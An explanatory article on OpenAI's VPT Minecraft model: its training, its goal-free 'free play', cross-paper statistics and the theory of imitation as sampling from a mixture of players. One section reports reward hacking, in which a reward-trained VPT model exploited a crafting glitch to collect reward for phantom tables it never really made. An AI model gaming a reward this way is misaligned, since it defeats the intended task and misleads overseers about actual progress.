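# What OpenAI's VPT Minecraft model does when left to play freely

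## How VPT was trained and what playing freely means

Video PreTraining (VPT) is a method for training a neural network to operate a computer by imitating people in online videos. The resulting networks are also called VPT. OpenAI published the work in June 2022, with the video game Minecraft as its test case. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) describe it in full in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*.

After the imitation stage, the researchers put the network into new Minecraft worlds with no goal, instruction or reward. It chops down trees, swims, hunts animals and occasionally crafts a table. An onlooker could easily take it for a player pursuing goals. It could also be repeatedly sampling what one player or another might press next, with no overall objective. To decide between these readings, we need to know what the network learned from and exactly what the researchers ran.

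Stronger Minecraft agents have followed VPT. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that crafts an iron pickaxe from scratch when given that objective. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one that obtains diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer V4, an earlier leading agent. VPT remains convenient to study because OpenAI released the weights of a version trained only by imitation.

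### Survival mode and the first tools

Minecraft worlds are made of blocks of materials such as earth, stone, wood and ore. Players break blocks, carry them and place them elsewhere, and the game sets no required goal. In survival mode, players start with nothing, have to gather or craft every item, and must monitor their health and hunger bars. A full day and night lasts twenty minutes of real time, and hostile creatures such as zombies appear in the dark.

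Minecraft's technology tree is the order in which items become available. Hitting a tree trunk for about three seconds yields a log. The player can turn logs into planks, and planks into sticks or a crafting table, in a small crafting grid in the inventory. Placing the table on the ground and opening it gives the player a larger grid, where planks and sticks make a wooden pickaxe. The player can use this pickaxe to mine cobblestone, which combines with sticks to make stone tools. Iron and diamond come later. Baker and colleagues timed proficient players on this path. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds, wooden tools after 1.2 minutes and stone tools after 2.3 minutes, while a diamond pickaxe usually took more than 20 minutes.

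A network controlling the keyboard and mouse will not get far along this path by luck. At 20 actions a second, chopping one log takes about 60 consecutive attack actions, even for a player already facing the tree. A network that chose at random between attacking and not attacking at each step would succeed about once in 2^60 attempts, or one in a billion billion. The tree-chopping must therefore come from the training.

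### Working out which keys people pressed

A video of someone playing Minecraft shows the screen but not the key presses and mouse movements, which a model needs to learn to play by imitation. OpenAI therefore collected a small amount of play with the actions recorded, trained a network on it to infer actions from video, and used that network to label a much larger collection of videos.

For the recordings, Baker and colleagues hired players through the freelancing site Upwork at $20 an hour and gave them a modified copy of the game that saved every keypress and mouse movement alongside the video. At first they told players only to "play the survival mode of Minecraft like you normally would". Later they asked for some sessions spent mostly chopping trees. They trained the inverse dynamics model, the network that infers actions from video, on 1,962 hours of these two kinds of play.

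The inverse dynamics model takes in 128 consecutive frames and outputs an action for each. The task is fairly easy because the model can use later frames as well as earlier ones. If the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left, whatever they intended. Predicting the action from earlier frames alone is harder because, as OpenAI put it when announcing the work, it involves "inferring what the person wants to do and how to accomplish it". When the researchers trained both kinds of network on the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model was about a hundred times more data-efficient.

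The researchers then ran the inverse dynamics model over the online videos in overlapping windows, keeping only its labels for the middle half of each window, where there were frames on both sides. The model got about nine in ten keypresses right on contractor recordings held back from training, so its labels are good but imperfect estimates.

### Whose play went into the training set

The online videos came from keyword searches. The search phrases that Baker and colleagues list include "minecraft survival for beginners", "minecraft survival let's play episode 1", "minecraft survival fresh start" and "minecraft survival for noobs", along with "episode 1" in several other languages. A few are broader, such as "minecraft survival longplay". The researchers threw out any video whose title or description contained an excluded term. Some of these terms were for other hardware and controls ("ps4",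 "xbox 360", "pocket edition"), and others were for a different sort of game or footage ("multiplayer", "skyblock", "timelapse", "animation") or for videos with little play ("how to install"). About 270,000 hours of video remained.

The researchers then filtered the videos a second time, using the images. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, sorted 8,800 video frames into three groups: clean survival mode, survival mode with something laid over it (such as a channel logo or the player's face), and everything else. Survival mode shows health and hunger bars at the bottom of the screen. Creative mode, in which players have almost unlimited materials, lacks both bars, so it went into the third group. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over the videos at three frames a second. They selected videos in which at least 80 per cent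 of the frames were classed as clean survival mode, then kept only the clean stretches of five seconds or longer. That left about 70,000 hours of video.

The researchers selected footage to resemble the environment in which they would test the network, not to give it a goal. But the selection determined whose habits the network copied. Most of the search phrases targeted beginner videos, tutorials or new worlds, and people in new worlds chop trees. Excluding creative mode also removed play in which nobody needs to gather wood. A network imitating these videos could be expected to head for trees whether or not it had any use for the wood, so tree-chopping alone is limited evidence of an objective. Because the filter cut footage out of videos, a clip may begin partway through an activity, with the reason for it in the removed footage.

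### The imitation loss

With labelled video in hand, the researchers trained the imitator by behavioural cloning: the network receives the frames up to some moment and has to predict the action the player took at that moment. For one stretch of video the training problem is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_T)$$

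Here *T* is the number of frames in the stretch and *t* is the current step. The observation *o_t* is the picture on the screen at step *t*, and the action *a_t* is the combination of keys and mouse movement at that step. The imitating network, *π_θ*, assigns a probability to every action it could take, and *θ* represents its adjustable weights. The inverse dynamics model is *p_IDM*, and the sign ~ means that the label *a_t* comes from its predictions. This model uses the whole stretch, *o_1* to *o_T*, while the imitating network uses only the frames up to *o_t*, because later frames don't exist yet in a live game.

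The quantity −log *π_θ* is a penalty that is larger the lower the probability the network gave to the player's action. The penalty is zero for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for one half, and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty over all the video.

The formula has no term that rewards outcomes in the game, such as collecting a log, crafting a table or surviving another minute, and none that penalizes death. The network is trained to imitate a player in the videos who walks past a tree just as much as one who chops it down. It did not play the game during this stage, so its weights were never adjusted for the results of its own actions. Baker and colleagues trained it for 30 passes over the recorded clips, after removing frames in which the player did nothing. This took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

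The formula shows that nobody gave the network an objective directly, but the network could still have learned one from the data. The players had many objectives, which shaped the keypresses that the network learned to predict. A network could in principle become good at prediction by working somewhat like a player with a purpose.

### Several models called VPT

The network at this point is the foundation model. OpenAI trained it in three sizes, the largest with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and then trained copies further in different ways. The code release for the paper, OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), offers these models as separate downloads.

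| Model | Training after the foundation stage | Furthest point reached in the technology tree |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | None | Crafting table |
| Early-game model | Imitation of about 3,000 hours of video showing the start of new worlds | Crafting table, more often |
| House model | Imitation of about 420 hours of contractors building a basic house | Stone tools |
| Reward-trained model | Reinforcement learning over about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes | Diamond pickaxe, in 2.5 per cent of episodes |

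The early-game and house models were trained with the same kind of loss, and only the players they imitate are different. For the early-game model, the researchers chose videos whose descriptions contained phrases such as "new world" or "from scratch", and used the first five minutes of each. For the house model, they asked contractors to start in a new world and build a simple house, mainly of wood, dirt and sand. Many of the contractors spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, so the recordings include a lot of early crafting as well as building.

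The reward-trained models were trained differently, by reinforcement learning, in which the network plays the game itself and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Baker and colleagues gave a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, for instance 1 for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for the diamond pickaxe. They also penalized the network for straying too far from the action probabilities of the model it started from. The release contains three reward-trained models, each started from a different model trained without reward. The one that makes diamond pickaxes started from the early-game model. Because this training rewards outcomes, it would not be surprising if it produced a model with an objective.

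Later writers often call any of these models "VPT", so it can be hard to tell which one they mean. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) write that VPT very consistently goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs, and crafts and mines its way onward from there. They were studying the reward-trained model. A reader who took the remark to be about the foundation model could wrongly conclude that it had already been shown to have a consistent objective. Ryu and colleagues also mean the reward-trained model when they describe VPT as behavioural cloning followed by some 230,000 hours of reinforcement learning. In *GROW*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare their own agent with a "VPT" of 248 million parameters, but OpenAI released foundation, early-game and reward-trained models of that size.

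### Free play

In free play, the foundation model plays Minecraft with its weights fixed and without instructions. Baker and colleagues start it in a survival world and let it play for 60 minutes, which is three Minecraft days and nights. At 20 actions a second, it takes 72,000 consecutive actions. It uses the same keyboard and mouse controls as a person, except that it can't type text. It receives the screen image shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, with the health bar, hunger bar and row of carried items still visible. The game software also records the exact inventory, which the researchers use for their statistics but do not feed to the model.

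At each step the model assigns probabilities to more than 8,000 combinations of keys and, if the mouse is to move, to 121 possible movements. The program then draws an action at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives 70 per cent to walking on and 30 per cent to turning towards a pig, the program will turn about three times in ten, whereas it would never turn if it always took the most likely action. Over an hour, an action with a steady probability of one in a thousand would come up about 72 times. Jucys and colleagues, working with the reward-trained model, give the default sampling temperature as 1. Temperature is a setting that can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw, and at 1 it leaves them unchanged.

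If the model dies by drowning, falling from a height or losing a fight, the hour continues. The model drops everything it was carrying and reappears near its original starting point in the same world, as a human player would. The researchers leave the network's short memory intact, so the last frames before a death can still influence the first actions after it.

Machine-learning researchers would call a run of this kind an unconditioned rollout. "Unconditioned" means that the model has no input for a goal, such as an instruction, a target item or a picture of the desired result. Baker and colleagues note that they cannot ask the model to perform a specific task, though they did experiment separately with a version that takes text. Every action still depends on the frames so far, *o_1* to *o_t* in the formula above, and in practice on the most recent few seconds of them. A tree trunk filling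 the screen makes attacking likely, and an open crafting grid makes cursor movement likely. The surroundings therefore partly direct the model's behavior, as an instruction would. A model that starts in a forest has trunks in front of it from the first second, while one that starts on a beach may not come across any for minutes, so the two runs can look quite different even though the network, its weights and its lack of instructions are the same.

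## What the model does in an hour of free play

Baker and colleagues ran the foundation model through 2,500 60-minute episodes of free play, a total of 180 million actions. They watched what the model did and averaged how many of certain items it gathered or made per episode. They repeated the measurement during training, and the averages levelled off about a third of the way through.

Much of the activity OpenAI describes involves wood. The model hits tree trunks until logs drop, turns some into planks, and occasionally turns planks into sticks or a crafting table. It digs up dirt, sand and gravel, which a player can collect without tools. It picks flowers and makes dyes from them, and it gathers and eats berries and mushrooms. It hunts animals and, according to OpenAI, eats the meat. At night it kills zombies. When it finds a village, which is a group of buildings generated by the game,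 it opens chests and takes rare items. It can also swim and find its way over uneven ground.

The model also pillar jumps. In this technique, a player looks down, jumps, and places a block underneath before landing, ending up one block higher. Repeating this builds a column, which the player can use to climb out of a pit, for example. Minecraft has no command for pillar jumping, so the model has to hold a block and time a click within each of several jumps in a row. It learned to do this from videos.

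The evidence for these behaviors is uneven. Baker and colleagues plotted averages for logs, planks, crafting tables, total crafting and digging without tools, but gave a figure in the text only for crafting tables. They call the number of sticks "non-negligible". For the flowers, dyes, food, hunting, zombies, village chests, swimming and pillar jumping, they offer only a description and sample videos. A video shows that the model can do something, but not how often it does it.

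### Crafting tables per hour

The foundation model made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, or about 475 over 2,500 hour-long episodes. The contractors, whom Baker and colleagues describe as proficient, averaged 5.44 in an hour, about 29 times as many.

Players can reuse a crafting table, but it is often easier to leave the old one behind and make another, since a table takes only four planks, which is what one log yields. This may help explain the contractors' rate of 5.44. Some contractors also had instructions that would raise the count, such as starting a new world every 30 minutes, and Baker and colleagues do not specify which sessions they used for the average. The factor of 29 shows how far the model falls short of capable players. Because the contractors are not the people the model learned to imitate, its shortfall against its own training data could be smaller or larger.

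When Baker and colleagues trained a series of models on different amounts of play, only those trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. Even with the full 70,000 hours, the foundation model did not reach the next step in the technology tree, a wooden pickaxe.

After further imitation training, the early-game model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model, and the house model made 213 times as many. If the baseline for both is 0.19 tables an hour, they made about 0.5 and 40 an hour. Forty an hour is seven times the contractors' rate and far more than building a house requires.

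### A second test of the foundation model

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested VPT independently in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, the paper that introduced the agent Dreamer 4. Following OpenAI's procedure, they ran VPT for comparison in random worlds for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each. They recorded the share of episodes in which the model obtained each item at least once, rather than the average number of items.

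The paper's main text discusses only VPT's early-game model, labeled "finetuned", because it did better. An appendix also gives results for the foundation model, which lacks that finetuning and is labeled "pretrained".

| Item | Foundation model: share of episodes | Foundation model: average time to first item | Early-game model: share of episodes | Early-game model: average time to first item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
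| Log | 81.9% | 9.1 min | 84.3% | 6.3 min |
| Planks | 30.6% | 25.2 min | 65.3% | 14.2 min |
| Stick | 30.3% | 32.0 min | 52.6% | 24.0 min |
| Crafting table | 1.7% | 41.4 min | 4.7% | 27.5 min |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Cobblestone | 4.8% | – | 6.9% | – |

The times are averages over successful episodes only. The foundation model got no logs in nearly one in five of the hour-long episodes. It had planks in fewer than a third of episodes and a crafting table in 17 out of 1,000. It never had a wooden pickaxe, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that it stops at the crafting table. If it made one in more than about 0.3 per cent of episodes, a pickaxe would very probably have appeared in a test of this size.

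The cobblestone is puzzling because a player normally needs a pickaxe to mine it. Hafner and colleagues explain that the early-game model got small amounts of stone and iron by accident, for instance from chests or from ground blown up by a creeper, an exploding monster. The foundation model probably got its cobblestone in the same way. Having sticks doesn't necessarily mean the model crafted them, because they sometimes drop from broken leaves, and an agent that chops at trees for an hour may pick some up. The percentages therefore show what the model obtained, only some of which it mined or crafted itself.

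### Why 0.19 tables and 1.7 per cent differ

An average of 0.19 tables an hour suggests a table in about one hour out of five or six. Hafner and colleagues found one in 59, or 1.7 per cent. Luck can't explain the difference, because with 1,000 episodes, chance would rarely shift a rate of 1.7 per cent by as much as one percentage point.

An average counts every table, whereas a success rate treats an hour with ten tables the same as an hour with one. If *p* is the share of hours with at least one table, and *k* is the average number of tables in those hours, then

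$$\text{average tables per hour} = p \times k$$

With *p* at 0.017, an average of 0.19 requires a *k* of about 11, so the foundation model would have to make no tables in most hours and about eleven in each of the few hours when it made any. If it made tables one at a time and independently, the share of hours with at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.19), or about 17 per cent, ten times the share Hafner and colleagues found.

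Eleven crafting tables in an hour is possible, since they take only 44 planks, or eleven logs. Holding shift while crafting makes as many of an item as the ingredients allow, so a model with a pile of planks could turn them all into tables with one click. The house model, a close relative of the foundation model, makes about 40 tables an hour, which suggests that it does something like this.

Hafner and colleagues identify their model by its training, not its size, so they may have used one of the smaller foundation models. But the smaller models crafted more than the largest in OpenAI's own tests, so using one would have raised the crafting rate, not lowered it. A mix-up of versions is also unlikely, because the two teams agree closely on how the early-game model compares with the foundation model. The early-game model made 2.5 times as many tables in OpenAI's test, and it had a table in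 2.8 times as many episodes in the later one. A slight difference in how the game drew its menus is harder to rule out. The model has to find small squares with a cursor in an image 128 pixels wide, so such a difference could hurt crafting more than chopping.

The counting method might also contribute. A player can break a placed table and pick it up again, so a count of tables entering the inventory could include the same table twice. The software that Baker and colleagues used recorded both the inventory and the game's own statistics. Their phrase "game statistics such as crafting and collection rates" suggests that they used the game's own count, but doesn't confirm it.

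Bulk crafting seems the most likely explanation. Neither team published how many tables the model made in each episode, which would settle the question, but anyone could run the released model and count. For now, the average of one table in about five hours is a fair estimate of the model's total output but a poor guide to a typical hour, in which the model almost certainly makes no table.

### Tables that nobody made

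A glitch in Minecraft is another reason to doubt the counts. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of AI systems behaving unexpectedly, describes how the glitch affected VPT. Jeff Clune, one of the VPT researchers, co-wrote the collection.

Clicking an item in Minecraft's recipe book fills the crafting grid with its ingredients. If the player closes the inventory after clicking but before the grid fills, the item can appear in the inventory without being crafted. The player keeps the ingredients but can't use the item. When OpenAI trained the foundation model further with reinforcement learning, the reward program counted these phantom items as real. The model learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way, which left it without a working table for making a pickaxe.

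Dharna and colleagues report the glitch in reward training that started from the foundation model. It did not occur in training that started from the early-game model. They do not discuss free play, where the glitch may be rarer because no reward strengthens the habit. The model would produce a phantom table only when it happened to click and close the inventory too quickly. It may well do that sometimes, since it must have done so at least once in reward training before the reward could strengthen the habit.

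Whether the published figures include phantom tables again depends on how each paper counted tables. The glitch does not register as a crafting event. If Baker and colleagues took their 0.19 from crafting events, it contains no phantom tables. If they took it from the inventory, some of the 475 tables may be phantoms, which would make the true rate lower. Hafner and colleagues appear to have counted any item that reached the inventory, because they credited VPT with stone that it had not mined. Their 1.7 per cent could therefore include phantoms too. The glitch can only raise a count, so both figures may be too high, though nobody has shown that they are.

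The account also fits poorly with one of OpenAI's results. Dharna and colleagues write that the foundation model, when trained further with rewards, failed to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe. Baker and colleagues reported that reward training from the same starting point got as far as furnaces and iron ore, and mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe. The two papers may be describing different runs.

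### Results from other versions of VPT

Two further papers contain results that a reader could mistake for the foundation model's free play. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (2023), Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues present DECKARD, an agent that uses a language model to guess which items it must make first to get others. They compare it with VPT "without any additional finetuning". When both explored freely, VPT took about three times as long as DECKARD to start mining cobblestone with a wooden pickaxe. They also tested VPT on single items, from logs and sand up to stone pickaxes and glass, but show its success rates only in a chart, without exact numbers.

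The model file that Nottingham and colleagues list is the house model, which can make stone tools, so its use of a wooden pickaxe does not necessarily contradict either of the tests above. Their phrase "without additional finetuning" means that they added no training of their own. They also replaced the game's crafting screen with 254 actions, each of which makes an item instantly if the ingredients are available. This removed the step at which the foundation model usually fails. They gave VPT 50 seconds to find a log or sand and a little over four minutes for everything else. The foundation model took nine minutes on average to get its first log in the hours when it got one, so it would do badly under these limits regardless of what it could do in an hour.

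For *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) collected 500 episodes from pre-trained VPT models to test a method for splitting play into separate skills. They describe the play as human-like but imperfect, with wandering and redundant actions. They kept only episodes in which the model collected two blocks of stone, so the sample can't show how often it succeeds. The skills they label include crafting a wooden pickaxe, which the foundation model never did in 1,000 hours, so the episodes almost certainly came from another version.

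### How human the hour is

The kinds of behavior seen in free play are roughly those of human early-game play. Everything Baker and colleagues list is something people do in a new world, but some common activities are missing. The foundation model makes no tools, and building a shelter is not on the list. OpenAI mentions rudimentary shelters only for the house model.

The model also gets these items in the right order. On average it collects its first log after 9 minutes and makes planks after 25, sticks after 32 and a crafting table after 41. But the game's technology tree enforces most of this sequence. Any agent that crafts a table must first get logs and make planks, whether or not it is working towards a table.

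The model is much slower than a person, although the usual comparison exaggerates the difference. The median of 50 seconds for a person to make a crafting table comes from contractors who had reason to hurry, because OpenAI had asked them to get a diamond pickaxe within 20 minutes. Someone playing for fun might well spend the first few minutes looking around. Even so, chopping a log takes three seconds once the player is facing a tree, and few people would need nine minutes to get one.

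In a half-minute clip, the model chopping a tree looks much like a beginner doing the same. A beginner usually wants the wood for something, but in more than 60% of the hour-long sessions in which the foundation model collected logs, it never had any planks.

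## What it means to sample from a mixture of players

In most of the hours in which the foundation model collects any logs, it wanders off without using them. A person who did this would probably have changed their mind. One explanation for the model's behavior is that it has no plan, because it samples from a mixture of players. It would then give each action a probability that reflects how often people took it in similar situations, whatever they were trying to do.

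### The mixture formula

For an imitator that has learned its training data perfectly, the claim is

$$p(a \mid h) = \sum_{g} p(g \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, g)$$

Here *a* is the next action and *h* is the history, which for VPT means the frames so far. The latent intention *g* is whatever the player is currently trying to do, such as building a shelter or looking for a cave. It isn't given in the video, so the model can only infer it. *p(g | h)* is the fraction of players with history *h* who have intention *g*, and *p(a | h, g)* is the fraction of players with both that history and that intention who then take action *a*.

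VPT samples each action, so it does not always do what a person would be most likely to do next. Whether its play is undirected and short-sighted is an open question.

The formula describes the network's output probabilities, not how the network computes them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shaking the foundations* that the developers of such models usually don't know what the hidden factor is, so they train the network on the left-hand side of the formula and never calculate the right. The same players could also be grouped in many ways, such as builders and explorers, or beginners and experts. Calling the output a mixture is not very informative for a single action, since any set of probabilities can be split up like this. It is more informative for a series of actions, because the groups predict which actions will occur together.

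### Why the cloning loss leads to the mixture

Take a history *h* that occurs many times in the training videos, and let *p(a | h)* be the share of occasions on which the player took action *a*. The average penalty for the model's probabilities *π_θ* is

$$-\sum_a p(a \mid h)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = -\sum_a p(a\mid h)\log p(a\mid h) \;+\; \sum_a p(a \mid h)\log\frac{p(a\mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}$$

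The sum that contains only *p* depends only on the players, so training can't reduce it. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the model's probabilities equal the players' frequencies and positive otherwise, so the model gets the lowest possible penalty by matching those frequencies. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result for behavioural cloning in general, assuming unlimited data. To get the mixture formula, we group the occasions by what the player was trying to do and add up the groups.

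Suppose that 34 per cent of players place a block in the next second. A model that gives this a probability of 34 per cent has an average penalty of 0.64. The penalty rises to 0.69 at a probability of 50 per cent, to 0.85 at 10 per cent, and to infinity at zero. The loss is therefore higher for a model that gives too little probability to what a minority of players do.

VPT can only approximate this ideal. The inverse dynamics model mislabels some keypresses, and because hardly any history occurs twice, the network has to generalize from similar ones. Every frame also counts equally in the loss, so the mixture weights players by how much footage they uploaded. Someone who uploaded a hundred hours of play has a hundred times the weight of someone who uploaded one.

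### Builders and explorers

Suppose that 60 per cent of players are builders, who place a block in any given second with probability 0.5. The other 40 per cent are explorers, who do so with probability 0.1. Before the model has any observations, the probability of a placement in the next second is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Once a block has gone down, the player is more likely to be a builder. Bayes' rule gives the new shares: multiply each group's share by the probability that its members would do what has just happened, then rescale so that the shares add up to one. After placements in three consecutive seconds,

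$$p(\text{builder} \mid \text{three placements}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5^3}{0.6 \times 0.5^3 + 0.4 \times 0.1^3} = \frac{0.075}{0.0754} \approx 0.995$$

The builders' share rises from 60 per cent to 88 after one placement, 97 after two and 99.5 after three. By then, the probability of another placement in the next second has risen from 34 to almost 50 per cent. If three seconds pass without a placement instead, the builders' share falls from 60 to 20 per cent, and the probability of a placement in the next second falls from 34 to 18 per cent.

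In free play, the placed blocks on the screen are the model's own. It predicts its next action from them just as it would if a human player had placed them, so it acts like a builder after a few chance placements at the start, or like an explorer after a few idle seconds.

How long this lasts depends on the model's memory, which covers only a few seconds, and on what is in view. Suppose the view then shows only sky for a while, and builders and explorers act the same way when looking at it. Once the frames with the placements have dropped out of memory, nothing distinguishes the two groups, and the builders' share returns to 60 per cent. If a half-built wall is still in view, the share stays higher even without any memory of the placements, because people standing in front of half-built walls are often builders.

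### Three meanings of "mixture"

People who call VPT a mixture of players may have any of three things in mind:

- **A fixed player.** The model behaves like one person drawn at random for the whole run. One run might be an hour of building and the next an hour of exploring.
- **A changing player.** The model behaves like one person for a few seconds, then like another. It might lay part of a wall and then leave it to look for a cave.
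- **A blended player.** The model behaves at every moment like an average of everyone, and so like nobody in particular.

All three produce the same average number of blocks in an hour when applied to the builders and explorers, but they differ in how the blocks are spread between and within runs. In the table, the changing player switches at random every five seconds. The last two columns pool placements from many runs.

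| | Average blocks per hour | Standard deviation between runs | Probability of a placement one second after another | Probability of a placement one minute after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed player | 1,224 | 706 | 45% | 45% |
| Changing player | 1,224 | 37 | 43% | 34% |
| Blended player | 1,224 | 28 | 34% | 34% |

With a fixed player, some runs contain about 1,800 blocks and others about 360, with almost none in between. With a changing or blended player, nearly every run contains about 1,224. We can only tell these two apart by looking within a run, because the changing player places blocks in short bursts while the blended player spreads them evenly.

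A perfect imitator that remembered the whole run would act like a fixed player, even though nobody picks a player at the start. Write *o* for a frame and *h_t* for everything up to step *t*. If the next frame depends on what the player does but not on why, then

$$\prod_t p(a_t \mid h_t)\, p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) \;=\; \sum_g p(g) \prod_t p(a_t \mid h_t, g)\, p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The left side is the probability that the imitator, drawing one action at a time, produces a particular run. The right side is the probability that a randomly chosen player with a fixed intention produces it. They are equal because the imitator updates the shares after every action, as in the example above. In each run it soon acts almost entirely like one group, but over many runs, 60 per cent are still builders' runs. Real players change their minds, and a perfect imitator would switch goals just as often.

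An imitator that forgets its earlier actions switches between players over time instead of imitating one throughout. The switches need not come at regular intervals, because recent block placements make new ones more likely, and the new ones replace the forgotten ones as evidence of which player it is imitating. With no memory and no clues on the screen, the imitator in effect draws a new player for every action, so its behavior is a blend of all the players.

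VPT has a short memory, so its free play should look as if the player changes from time to time, but less often when the game world preserves signs of what it was doing. The abandoned logs fit this, but they would also fit a single player who was bad at crafting or who chopped wood for no particular reason.

Large differences between VPT's runs don't show that each run imitates one fixed player either. Most of the crafting tables probably come from a few runs, as we would expect if the player were fixed. But one click can make a whole batch, so an intention that lasts only a second could produce the same pattern.

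### Blends within a single action

A model can also blend players within one action, by combining one person's keypresses with another's. This happened in an early version of VPT that decided separately whether to press each key. Baker and colleagues give the example of a situation where half the players walk forward while attacking, and the other half step left while dropping an item. Each of the four keys is down half the time. A model that treats the keys as independent can match those four frequencies, but only one in eight of its actions is a combination the players used, and in one in sixteen it presses none of the keys.

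The early version spent much of its time doing nothing, even though the researchers had removed every frame without an action from its training data. The released version chooses whole combinations of keys but still chooses the direction of mouse movement separately, so it can occasionally combine one player's keypresses with another player's mouse movement.

Datres and colleagues tested what happens when a model averages the actions themselves. They built four simple navigation tasks with several equally good routes past obstacles, and trained models on examples of all the routes. A model that could output only one route for each situation learned their average, which was not a valid route, and failed every time on all four tasks. The averaging model also failed every time with a surgical robot, when trained on two ways of grasping a piece of tissue. Another model, which dropped one of the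 two grasps during training and always used the other, succeeded 85 per cent of the time.

VPT outputs a probability for each distinct action, so it can assign probability to both "turn left" and "turn right" without averaging them into "go straight on". Its success at chopping trees supports this. But the one-grasp robot shows that a model can perform well after losing much of the variety in its data, so competent play is not evidence that VPT samples from the full range of players.

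Covering the full range doesn't guarantee success either. In the two hardest navigation tasks, which had 16 routes each, the models that reproduced nearly all of the routes succeeded only 37 to 52 per cent of the time, often because they produced invalid paths that lay between the valid ones.

Differences between players matter only where the players act differently. Datres and colleagues estimated that demonstrators in five standard robot-simulation datasets averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 distinct options per situation. Minecraft offers far more freedom, but players may still act mostly alike in the first few minutes, since someone who wants a house and someone who wants a pickaxe both start by chopping a tree. An observer who sees the model chop that tree can't tell which player it resembles, or whether it resembles any one player for long.

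### When the model's own actions mislead it

People act on what they want and what they know. In free play, the program first samples an action. When the result appears on the screen, the model's probabilities shift as if a player had chosen that action for a reason. This can cause errors that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusions.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not told where the prize is, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty. It should predict a prize with a probability of 50 per cent, because its random choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of where the prize is.

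The error can reinforce itself over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. An imitator that treats its own choices as if the expert had made them multiplies its odds that a machine is the best by six each time it picks that machine. If the machine then fails to pay out, the imitator divides those odds by three, so they still double after a loss.

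In two of three sample runs of 20 plays, this imitator mostly played a wrong machine. In one of those two, it chose the same bad machine 19 times and won five of the 20 plays. A corrected imitator, which learned from the payouts but did not treat its own choices as evidence, settled on the best machine in all three of its runs. Three runs only illustrate the effect, but the arithmetic explains why it occurs.

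For VPT, it matters whether players differ in what they want or in what they know. If they differ only in what they want, there is no error. The model's placements make further placements more likely, which lets an imitator act like a consistent builder. The equation for whole runs holds, and the right proportion of runs are builders' runs.

Sampling from a mixture of players isn't equivalent to playing like one of them when the players know something about the world that the model doesn't. Someone in a video who digs straight down may have found a cave there earlier, and someone who walks steadily in one direction may be going home. If the model happens to start digging or walking in the same way, its probabilities shift towards those of a player who has a cave or a house to reach. It may then keep going even though there is neither, which could look like determination to an onlooker.

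Baker and colleagues did not test for this effect, so its size in VPT is unknown. VPT does not receive a list of its past keypresses, but the frames show most of what those keypresses did, so its own actions can still mislead it. However, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. A Minecraft screen shows nearby trees, health and the items in hand, which explain much of what a player does, but it doesn't show what the player remembers from ten minutes ago or from footage that the filter cut out.

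More videos of the same kind would not remove the error, because the model would only learn the patterns in the players' behavior more exactly. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the imitator act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done at each point. OpenAI trained the foundation model on recordings alone, so nobody could correct it this way.

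### Free runs in Bleeding Edge

Testing the mixture account requires a situation in which people do several clearly different things. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, found one in *Bleeding Edge*, a console game for two teams of four. Each team starts on a small island and leaves it by the left, middle or right jump pad, each of which throws players to a different part of the main island. Walking straight to a pad takes about ten seconds.

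Researchers trained a model similar to VPT on 9,875 hours of recorded matches. Its only input was the screen image, and its context covered about three seconds of play. They then ran it 1,000 times without giving it a goal, starting each run at one of four points chosen at random. It reached a jump pad in 56 per cent of the runs, whereas an agent pressing buttons at random never did.

Jelley and colleagues report that the model used all three pads in proportions similar to those of people, with a bias towards the middle one. They give no percentages for the human players, so it is hard to tell how close the match was. The middle bias alone would be weak evidence of sampling, because a blended player drawn equally to the left and the right might also end up in the middle. The runs that ended at the side pads are stronger evidence, because they show that the model didn't simply average the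 routes.

Those runs also lasted longer than the model's memory. After the model turns left, the left pad is in front of it, and most people with that view keep going, so the model can reach the pad without remembering the turn. Even if the model switched from imitating one player to another during the walk, it would look like the same player throughout.

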